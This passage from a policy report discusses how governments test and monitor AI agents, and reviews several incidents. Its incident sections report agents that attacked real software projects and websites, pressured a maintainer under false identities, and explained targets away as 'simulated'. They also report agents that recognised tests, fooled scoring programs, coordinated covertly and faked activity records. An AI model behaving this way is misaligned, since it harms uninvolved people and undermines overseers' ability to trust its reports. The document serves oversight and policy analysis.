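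|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

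The result for the other five models is only weak evidence in their favour, because 44 runs without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of almost 7 per cent. The figure of 10 in 122 is also not a good estimate of how often agents behave this way. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. AISI said this did not fully explain what happened, because agents also broke the limits in runs with correct instructions.

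Another possible cause, according to OpenAI (2026), is that the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several they could not, but did not explain how the agents were allowed to use the internet. AISI had previously thought that models trained to behave well did not need such guidance. AISI also admitted that it had not reviewed the risks of open internet access quickly enough as models became more capable.

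#### What AISI found about the causes

On 23 October, AISI published a detailed analysis, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers returned to the moment just before the agent submitted the malicious code. Like most agents on long tasks, it was relying on a written summary of its earlier work. The researchers added facts to the summary suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then had the model continue, with another program simulating the internet so that nobody could be harmed. Separately, they asked the model about the situation.

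With about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with 16 added facts, it went on with the attack in every run the researchers observed. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this experiment, including models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. This mismatch between answers and actions depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a mismatch in just three models, all from Anthropic.

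Järviniemi and colleagues also read the reasoning that the models wrote as they worked. Mythos 5 often justified its actions by claiming, on poor evidence, that its targets were part of a simulation. For example, it concluded that the maintainer of the software project was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such a file. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found led to the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

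The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", though they could not establish how it arose without detailed information about the model's training. Regulators can be more confident that testers have to give an agent a task and watch it to learn what it does. If testers had only asked Mythos 5 whether it should attack a stranger's project, they would have received a reassuring answer, and the model would still have gone on to attack it.

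#### Models that the public could not use in that form

Neither model was on sale in the form that AISI tested. AISI said there was no clear sign of similar activity outside testing, and OpenAI said the conditions did not reflect ordinary deployment. A regulator could not fairly cite the incident to claim that either company's customers had been in danger from the same behaviour.

The incident shows that the models' training was not enough to keep them within bounds without filters and with internet access. The safety of the released products therefore depends heavily on the filters, which a test of the model alone does not examine.

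It is also relevant to people with access to models that have fewer safeguards, such as developers' own engineers and outside testers. AISI concluded that harm may come from capable agents in internal research or privileged-access settings, as well as from people who misuse public models. The maintainer of the software project was neither a customer nor a tester, so a law that protects only users of released products would not have protected them.

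### The GPT-6 Astra simulations

AISI used what it learned from the incident to test GPT-6 Astra before its release, this time without a real internet connection. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues wrote 100 scenarios with the help of an AI model and ran each five times (*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, 2026). In a typical scenario, an agent had a difficult cyber challenge to solve, its earlier attempts had failed, and the internet appeared to be available by accident. Another AI model simulated the websites, software and people that the agent dealt with.

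Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra carried out an attack nobody had requested in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. AISI tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios. Some runs ended before the agent had finished, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

The wording of the instructions made a large difference. AISI took the ten scenarios in which Astra had misbehaved most often and added a line saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. The number of runs with unsanctioned attacks fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission for a specific action in 82 per cent of runs. It always received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and in 44 per cent of runs it treated that reply as permission.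 A real customer might well have said no, but a customer who had left the agent to work overnight would not have been there to answer.

#### From 29.2 per cent to the released product

The cyber classifiers were off in every run. Souly and colleagues thought OpenAI's safeguards would probably have blocked much of the behaviour, but they did not measure how much. AISI also wrote unusual scenarios to bring out this kind of behaviour. The 29 per cent figure therefore does not measure how often Astra attacks strangers during customers' tasks.

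To estimate the risk from the product, a regulator would also need to know how often customers' tasks resemble the scenarios and how often the safeguards fail. Suppose customers give Astra a million tasks a day, one in 10,000 of them resembles the scenarios, and the safeguards stop 95 per cent of the attacks. At the test's rate of 29.2 per cent, that would leave one or two attacks a day. If one task in 1,000 resembles the scenarios and the safeguards stop only 80 per cent, it would leave 58. AISI's test supplies the 29.2 per cent, but OpenAI holds most of the evidence about the other two figures.

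The test is better evidence that Astra is more inclined than GPT-5.6 Sol to do this when nothing stops it, but even that comparison depends on the scenario. In one of OpenAI's own tests, also without cyber safeguards, the company planted a tempting target next to a very difficult hacking task. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the planted target in 55.4 per cent of runs and Astra never did. OpenAI's system card concludes that Astra is "better aligned" than Sol. A regulator that saw only AISI's test would prefer Sol instead, and the two results can differ without either tester having made a mistake.

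The design of the simulation may also affect the results. OpenAI's system card, published on 3 September, gives earlier AISI results in which Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 per cent. AISI made the simulation more realistic after its early testing, and the two figures may not count exactly the same actions. But a regulator with a limit of 20 per cent would have cleared the model on the earlier figure and restricted it on the later one.

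### Models that recognise a test

Astra often wrote in its reasoning that parts of its surroundings might not be real, and it sometimes correctly pointed out errors in the simulation. AISI regards this as the main limitation of its results. If Astra attacked only because it had worked out that nobody would suffer, the test would be much weaker evidence of how it behaves in the real world.

There is good evidence that recent models write about being tested more often than older ones. Apollo Research put a near-final version of Astra through six simulated environments and read its reasoning. At a high reasoning setting, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1 per cent of samples, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At Astra's highest setting, the figure was 50.6 per cent. Apollo had three days to run the tests and could see the model's reasoning on two of them. Apollo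 concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend).

These percentages are based only on what the models wrote. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention the possibility and act no differently. Apollo Research (2026) expects test recognition to become harder to detect, because more capable models should be better at concealing it.

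OpenAI found fewer signs that its models recognised an evaluation when it used real tasks. In its simulation based on staff coding work, Astra wrote about being evaluated in 9.6 per cent of cases, compared with 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original conversations. After OpenAI removed every case in which either model had mentioned an evaluation, Astra still received 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. This suggests that recognition does not explain all of Astra's improvement, although the remaining cases may include some in which a model recognised the evaluation without mentioning it.

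Disguising tests better may not fool agents that can explore their environment. In April 2026 AISI reported that, despite its countermeasures, an agent in an isolated test environment identified the institute by name, worked out who one of the agent's human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

A model that recognizes it is being tested may behave better or worse than it would in use. It may behave better because it concludes that someone is checking its conduct, which AISI thinks partly explains why Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 did not attack in the October experiments. It may also behave worse if it concludes that its targets are imaginary, as may have happened with Astra.

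Bad behaviour in a simulation still deserves attention because models can be wrong about what is real, and a model that attacks whenever it concludes that its surroundings are fake will sometimes attack something real. In July, Mythos 5 described real people as simulated. Anthropic reports four other incidents in which Claude models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the open internet. In a similar evaluation of OpenAI's models by the testing company Irregular, the name of an invented target happened to match a real website, and a model broke into that website.

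A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may act differently when it sees no sign of one, so its good behaviour in the test is much less reassuring. A regulator should therefore ask testers to report how often the model mentioned being tested, and to give separate results for the runs in which it did not.

### Testing the system instead of the model

The Singapore institute's guidance on testing complete systems, published in July 2026, deals most directly with the mismatch in safeguards, tools and tasks. The AI Security Institute summarises the guidance's main steps as identifying relevant risks, building a realistic test environment, assembling representative data, choosing suitable measures and combining several scoring methods.

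When a shop tests its refund chatbot, the main risks to check for are that it pays the wrong customer, pays the wrong amount or refuses a valid claim. The testers could connect the chatbot to a copy of the payment system, with the same instructions and spending limits as in real use. They could then give it past customer requests, including angry, confused and dishonest ones, and add cases that are rare but expensive.

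The guidance recommends measuring both the outcome and how the system reached it. If the chatbot pays the right amount without checking the order number, it may have been lucky. Looking at the steps also helps to catch forbidden shortcuts. AISI has found that every model it checked attempted these in some runs. A program can compare the payment with the correct amount, another AI model can judge whether the explanation was clear, and people can review a sample of both.

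Such a test is expensive to repeat for every product. When resources are limited, the French institute advises starting with a light test and investigating further only if it shows signs of trouble.

The larger difficulty is that national institutes usually cannot run these tests alone. The shop has the instructions, the customer requests and the payment system, while the developer controls the model and may change it without asking the shop. Someone has to be responsible for repeating the test after a change, and a general evaluation by AISI before the model's release cannot replace that repeat test. Even a realistic system test can miss rare failures, since a thousand correct refunds are still consistent with about three errors in the next thousand.

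### The case for testing before release

These weaknesses could be a reason for governments to focus on monitoring systems after release. That would be sensible for many products. If a chatbot issues a wrong refund, for example, the shop can correct the payment, apologise and fix the system.

Some harms cannot be reversed. If someone uses a model to help release a dangerous virus, investigating afterwards will not undo the deaths. A developer also cannot recall copies of a model's weights after publishing them. In these cases the first failure may matter most, so testers have to look for it in advance, even with imperfect tests.

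Other risks arise before release. In July, AI agents under test took action against real people and organisations that had no contract with the developer. OpenAI has since required its Astra-based models to pass evaluations of their behaviour before staff can use them, and it restricts their use for a period afterwards. It is better to check whether an agent oversteps its limits before staff use it than in the week before a public launch.

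Early tests can still be too short. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before letting its staff use Claude Mythos Preview widely as an agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the most worrying behaviour emerged only later, in monitored internal use. It concludes that testing before deployment is still necessary but cannot be the main means of control. In AISI's work, GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours to solve Zero Energy, so a 24-hour review would have ended before a typical attempt succeeded.

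A worrying test result before release can also give defenders time to prepare. After the Zero Energy results, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre urged British organisations to reconsider their risk assessments. He added that the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. GPT-6.2 Astra had already been on sale for two weeks by then, so an earlier warning would have been more useful.

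A regulator can use a pass from a pre-release test if it limits the pass to what the testers examined. It could accept the result for a named version of the model, with its filters on and a stated set of tools, and require the company to test again before changing any of these. If the model passed only because of its filters, the regulator could also forbid the company from selling access to the model without them.

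## Watching systems after release

Once a system is in use, someone has to notice when it goes wrong, report the problem, find the cause, retest the system after each update, and correct or withdraw it if necessary. Companies do most of this work because they hold the records and can change the system.

| Task | Who holds the evidence? | Who may demand records or action? | What part do the institutes play? |
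|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a problem | The provider, businesses that use the model, and victims | The AI Office, and sector regulators in their own fields | They study public data and repeat their own tests |
| Reporting it | Mainly the provider | The AI Office and California; New York from January 2027 | The AI Office receives reports by law, but AISI and the US centre do not |
| Investigating it | The provider and the victim | The AI Office, police, attorneys general and courts | AISI and the US centre need the company's consent |
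| Testing again after an update | The provider, and businesses with their own test cases | The AI Office, and some sector regulators | They can test by agreement or as paying customers |
| Correcting or withdrawing the system | The provider, and the business that runs the system | The European Commission, and some sector regulators | Outside the EU, they can only advise |

### Noticing that something is wrong

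In 2025 the American centre asked people who build and run AI systems what makes monitoring difficult. It held three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), who did not monitor any systems themselves, report the findings in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*.

One of the main difficulties they describe is that each company sees only part of what happens. A model's developer can record what users ask and what the model answers, but often does not know what happens next. A hospital that builds a tool on the model may know that a patient received the wrong dose, but not that the developer changed the model that morning. If a doctor consults a chatbot from a personal account, the hospital has no record of it.

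Workshop participants also said that they had no standards for what to measure and no clear plan for responding when the records show something odd. They discussed how people interact with AI systems more than the published papers did. Rao and colleagues think this may mean that researchers have neglected the subject. A bank can use ordinary software to measure how often its chatbot is offline, but it has to ask customers to find out whether they misunderstand the chatbot's answers.

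Victims sometimes notice a problem before the developer does. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the July attack on its own, days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own tests. But Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare health insurance scheme, did not notice when an OpenAI agent broke into one of its websites in June. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might never have become known if the company had not sent an email.

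### What an institute can see without company logs

AISI has tried to find out how people use AI agents, without asking any company for its logs. To do anything beyond writing text, an agent needs tools, such as a program that lets it send an email or move money. Developers openly publish many of these tools in packages that follow a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Stein (2026) collected and classified these public tools in *How are AI agents used*.

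Stein collected 73,338 possible packages from GitHub, where programmers share code, and from a registry called Smithery. He removed duplicates, packages that no user had starred and entries that were not tool packages, which left 19,388 packages containing 177,436 tools. A language model sorted the tools by whether they let an agent read information, reason about it or act on something outside itself. To check the model's labels, fourteen people with degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools, and they agreed with the model 81 per cent of the time.

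Stein estimated use from monthly downloads between November 2024 and February 2026, which were available for 3,854 of the packages. Tools for taking action rose from 27 to 65 per cent of downloads. About 90 per cent of downloads were for software and other IT work.

The study, part of a collaboration with the Bank of England, looked closely at payments. The number of packages with payment tools rose about 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The number of public tools of all kinds grew about 36-fold over roughly the same period, so the rise does not show that developers had become especially interested in payments.

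Public tools can give early warning of what ordinary users will soon have. An unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, four months before Anthropic built one into its chatbot and eight months before OpenAI did. A financial regulator that saw a new kind of payment tool spreading could ask banks about it before many customers used it.

The method has major limitations. A download shows that someone installed a package, but not that an agent used it, so Stein had to assume that each installation meant one use of every tool in the package. The count leaves out companies' private tools and the ready-made connections in chatbots such as Claude. Stein warns that the count may mostly show what programmers are trying out.

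Counting tools also reveals little about agents with general tools such as web browsers, because an agent can use the same browser to book a train or attack a website. General-purpose packages rose from 41 to 50 per cent of downloads, so the method is becoming less informative. It could not have revealed the Medicare breach, because that involved an agent inside OpenAI and finding it required reading the company's logs.

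### Who must report, and how quickly

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The code of practice adds deadlines, which run from when the provider learns that its model was involved. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. It must then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

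Articles 72 and 73 of the EU AI Act cover high-risk AI systems, such as those that select job applicants. The provider must collect data on how the system performs throughout its life, partly from the businesses that use it. It must normally report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days, with shorter limits for deaths and for disruption of critical infrastructure. These articles cover ordinary products that Article 55 does not. However, the EU has delayed the main duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts and toys.

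California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026), developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public can also report incidents, and reports include whether the incident involved a model in internal use, according to the legal text on CounselStack. A large developer that breaks the law can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

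Companies submit these reports confidentially, according to the website of Cal OES, the emergency office, so Californians may learn little from them. The office must send the legislature a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, with the first due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

New York's RAISE Act applies from the same day and has a shorter deadline. Large developers will have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it has occurred.

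#### Why California did not require a report on Hugging Face

A short deadline does little if the law covers few incidents. Jonathan Snow, an official at the emergency office, told a hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. KQED reports that the law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

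The exclusion is narrower than that account suggests. SB 53 also requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, when the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law excludes such deception only in an evaluation designed to bring it out, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking.

Sixteen days after Snow spoke, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) revealed that some of the agents had faked parts of their activity records. California could reasonably decide that these small-scale fakes did not increase the risk enough, but it now has evidence that was not public at the hearing. OpenAI wants a stronger law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

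### The Medicare portal

The Medicare breach caused little direct harm. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent got around blocks on a public statistics website and reached non-public files, including aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. The delay in telling anyone about the breach caused a larger scandal than the breach itself.

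Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of messages that the government released on 23 November. The table uses Australian dates.

| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach while reviewing old agent runs | 54 |
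| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness, tell the Australian Signals Directorate and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | Australia's AI Safety Institute learns of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister announces it | 97 |

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives the more familiar figure of 84 days. That figure runs from 18 June, the US date of the breach, to 10 September, the Australian date of the email's arrival, so about 83 days actually passed.

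#### When each deadline would have expired

None of the American or European duties clearly applied. If they had, each deadline would have run from when OpenAI learned of the breach, which was 12 August at the latest.

| Duty | Time allowed | Report due by | Who would have received it? | Why did it not clearly apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | 15 August | A New York state office | It was not yet in force |
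| EU code of practice, for a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 17 August | The AI Office | The model was unreleased and the victim was outside the EU |
| AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days | 27 August | A national authority in the EU | The agent was not a high-risk system on the EU market |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | 27 August | The Office of Emergency Services | The breach caused no injury or catastrophe |

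The longest of these deadlines would have required a report at least 14 days before OpenAI's email, and the shortest at least 26 days before. But none of them would have started counting during the first 54 days, because OpenAI had not yet found the breach. A company that rarely reads its logs can therefore meet every reporting deadline, unless the law also requires it to look for problems.

The reports would also not have gone to the affected organisation, because none of these duties requires a developer to notify an organisation whose systems its agent has broken into. Services Australia needed to know in August that its website had a weakness, and a confidential report in Sacramento would not have helped it.

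OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Kwon later told the inquiry that it was better to inform people "even with partial information", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports. A law could require companies to send a short warning to the victim and the government within a few days, and a full account within several weeks. The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting, and OpenAI has said it would welcome it.

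A government also has to be ready to receive a warning. Services Australia's staff checked the inbox once a day and did not take the portal offline until five days after the email arrived. They told the AI Safety Institute only after a minister's office raised the matter, partly because "we will get asked when they were advised". The institute apparently had no fixed role in such an incident, but it is now part of the taskforce reviewing the government's response.

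### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Two worked for METR and one for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits in July and August. METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the data.

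OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and let them question nine of its researchers. During the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the attack. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied a much fuller set. The investigators then traced a random sample of 100 messages to the agents that sent them, and concluded that they had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity.

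The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that nobody could solve by the permitted method, so they looked for ways to fool the program that scored them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total, an agent replaced the real command or its result with a fake. METR found only small experiments of this kind but could not rule out fakes that were harder to spot.

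The work resembled an audit in that outsiders examined original records, checked that they were nearly complete, questioned staff and published findings that embarrassed the company. A new test of the same models might never have reproduced what 1,200 agents did together over several days. But the investigators did not judge OpenAI against a law or standard, and nobody at OpenAI had to answer for the findings.

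OpenAI also had a large say in the scope. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. The agreed questions covered the agents' behaviour but not whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how well it had investigated or whether its planned repairs were adequate. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI told Mission Local that it remained an open question "what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it".

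Another weakness was that three people could not read all the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

METR admits that it did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some of its decisions about drafting and redactions. It stands by its conclusions. The admission makes the report more credible, but it also shows why a regulator should not need a company's invitation to investigate.

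A fuller investigation would trace the behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the company's planned fixes would address the cause. METR thinks this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. In the EU, the AI Office can already demand documents, and in August it asked providers how they monitor their models. California's attorney general has announced an investigation of the attack, while members of Congress have demanded OpenAI's records with little success.

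### Testing again after an update

An update that fixes one fault may cause another. According to LawAI, California requires a developer to publish a new report on a model's features and risks before releasing a substantially modified version. The rule does not require an outsider to test the new version.

Signatories to the EU's code of practice must update their report to the AI Office before releasing a change that undermines their reasons for considering a model's risks acceptable. They must normally also send an updated report every six months for their most capable models. After a substantial modification, high-risk systems will need a new conformity assessment, the formal check that a product meets the AI Act.

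Many updates will be too small to trigger any of these rules but large enough to affect customers. Suppose a shop's chatbot pays the wrong refund in 1 per cent of conversations, and an update to the underlying model raises this to 2 per cent. A tester would need about 2,300 conversations with each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. A shop with 10,000 conversations a day would have that many from the new version in its own records within six hours.

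The shop can limit the damage by giving the new version to 5 per cent of its customers first. Collecting 2,300 conversations would then take almost five days, but only about 23 more customers would receive a wrong refund than under the old version. Someone still has to check the refunds, because customers rarely complain when they receive too much.

All this depends on the shop knowing that the model has changed. The shop could insist on a contract that requires the developer to give notice of updates and keep the old version available for a few weeks. A large bank could probably get such terms, but a small shop would need a law or a standard contract.

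AISI could rerun a short set of tests on the most widely used models every month and look more closely when a score changes. This would be most useful for checking safeguards, since a small update can weaken a filter without any announcement.

### Correcting or withdrawing a system

The provider of a closed model can fix it or take it offline, and in the EU the Commission can order the provider to do so.

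After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI shut down and encrypted the research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents involved. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented METR from questioning the model or reproducing its behaviour. An order to withdraw a dangerous model should therefore require the company to keep a secure copy for investigators.

Victims can also correct their own systems, as Services Australia did by taking the portal offline. Kwon suggested that Australian organisations spend more on protecting their websites from AI agents. This is good advice because criminals use agents too, but it leaves victims paying for protection against a company's mistakes.

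### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, so there is a strong case against letting officials read the logs freely. Sharing personal data without users' consent may be illegal, and a company's contracts with business customers may forbid it. Even with names removed, the time and details of an incident can be enough to identify someone.

One way to protect users' privacy is to share only totals. Anthropic's tool Clio groups conversations by subject and reports the overall patterns. Rao and colleagues cite its designers' warning that more privacy means less detail. If a company hides any total below ten, a regulator may learn that 40,000 people asked about their medicines last week but not that six of them received dangerous advice. Totals are therefore useful for following trends but much less so for finding rare, serious failures.

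To investigate those failures, a regulator's staff could read selected records on the company's computers, with names removed where possible. The company would log which records they opened. METR worked in much this way at OpenAI. The Medicare and Hugging Face records came from the company's own tests, so customers' privacy was a weak reason to withhold them from investigators.

METR's experience also helps to answer the objection about trade secrets. Its private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published version and removed details of how it had trained the research model. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. OpenAI was evidently willing to let outsiders read material that it did not want competitors to see, and a regulator with a duty of confidentiality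 could have the same access.

Searching a company's records for past incidents can cost more than a government institute can afford. OpenAI said in late September or early October that its own search covered about 50 petabytes of data and cost more than $500,000 a day. The Straits Times reports that the company was searching back to November 2025. At that rate, the American centre's yearly budget of $10 million would pay for less than three weeks of searching. The company therefore has to pay for the search, while an institute or auditor checks a random sample for incidents the search missed.

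Most businesses need far less monitoring. The shop with the refund chatbot could record complaints and have someone read 100 conversations a week. A law that required every small business to search its logs as thoroughly as OpenAI does would probably lead many of them to keep fewer logs.

### Open-weight models

When people run an open-weight model on their own computers, the developer receives no logs. But a bank that uses Kimi K3 this way can keep records, and its regulator can demand them. The EU's high-risk rules will also apply to some of these systems, because they place duties on the businesses that supply and use a system, whichever model it contains.

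Criminals will not hand over their logs, so investigators have to look for traces elsewhere, such as in the records of victims or of companies that rent out computing power. Stein's method can also include agents that run on open-weight models, since these agents can download the same public tools, but it cannot show which model an agent uses or whether its owner is a criminal.

Some researchers have proposed digital identifiers that would let a website recognise an AI agent. These could help trace an honest company's mistake, but Rao and colleagues note that hostile users may remove them. Governments therefore still need to test for the most dangerous abilities before a developer publishes a model's weights.
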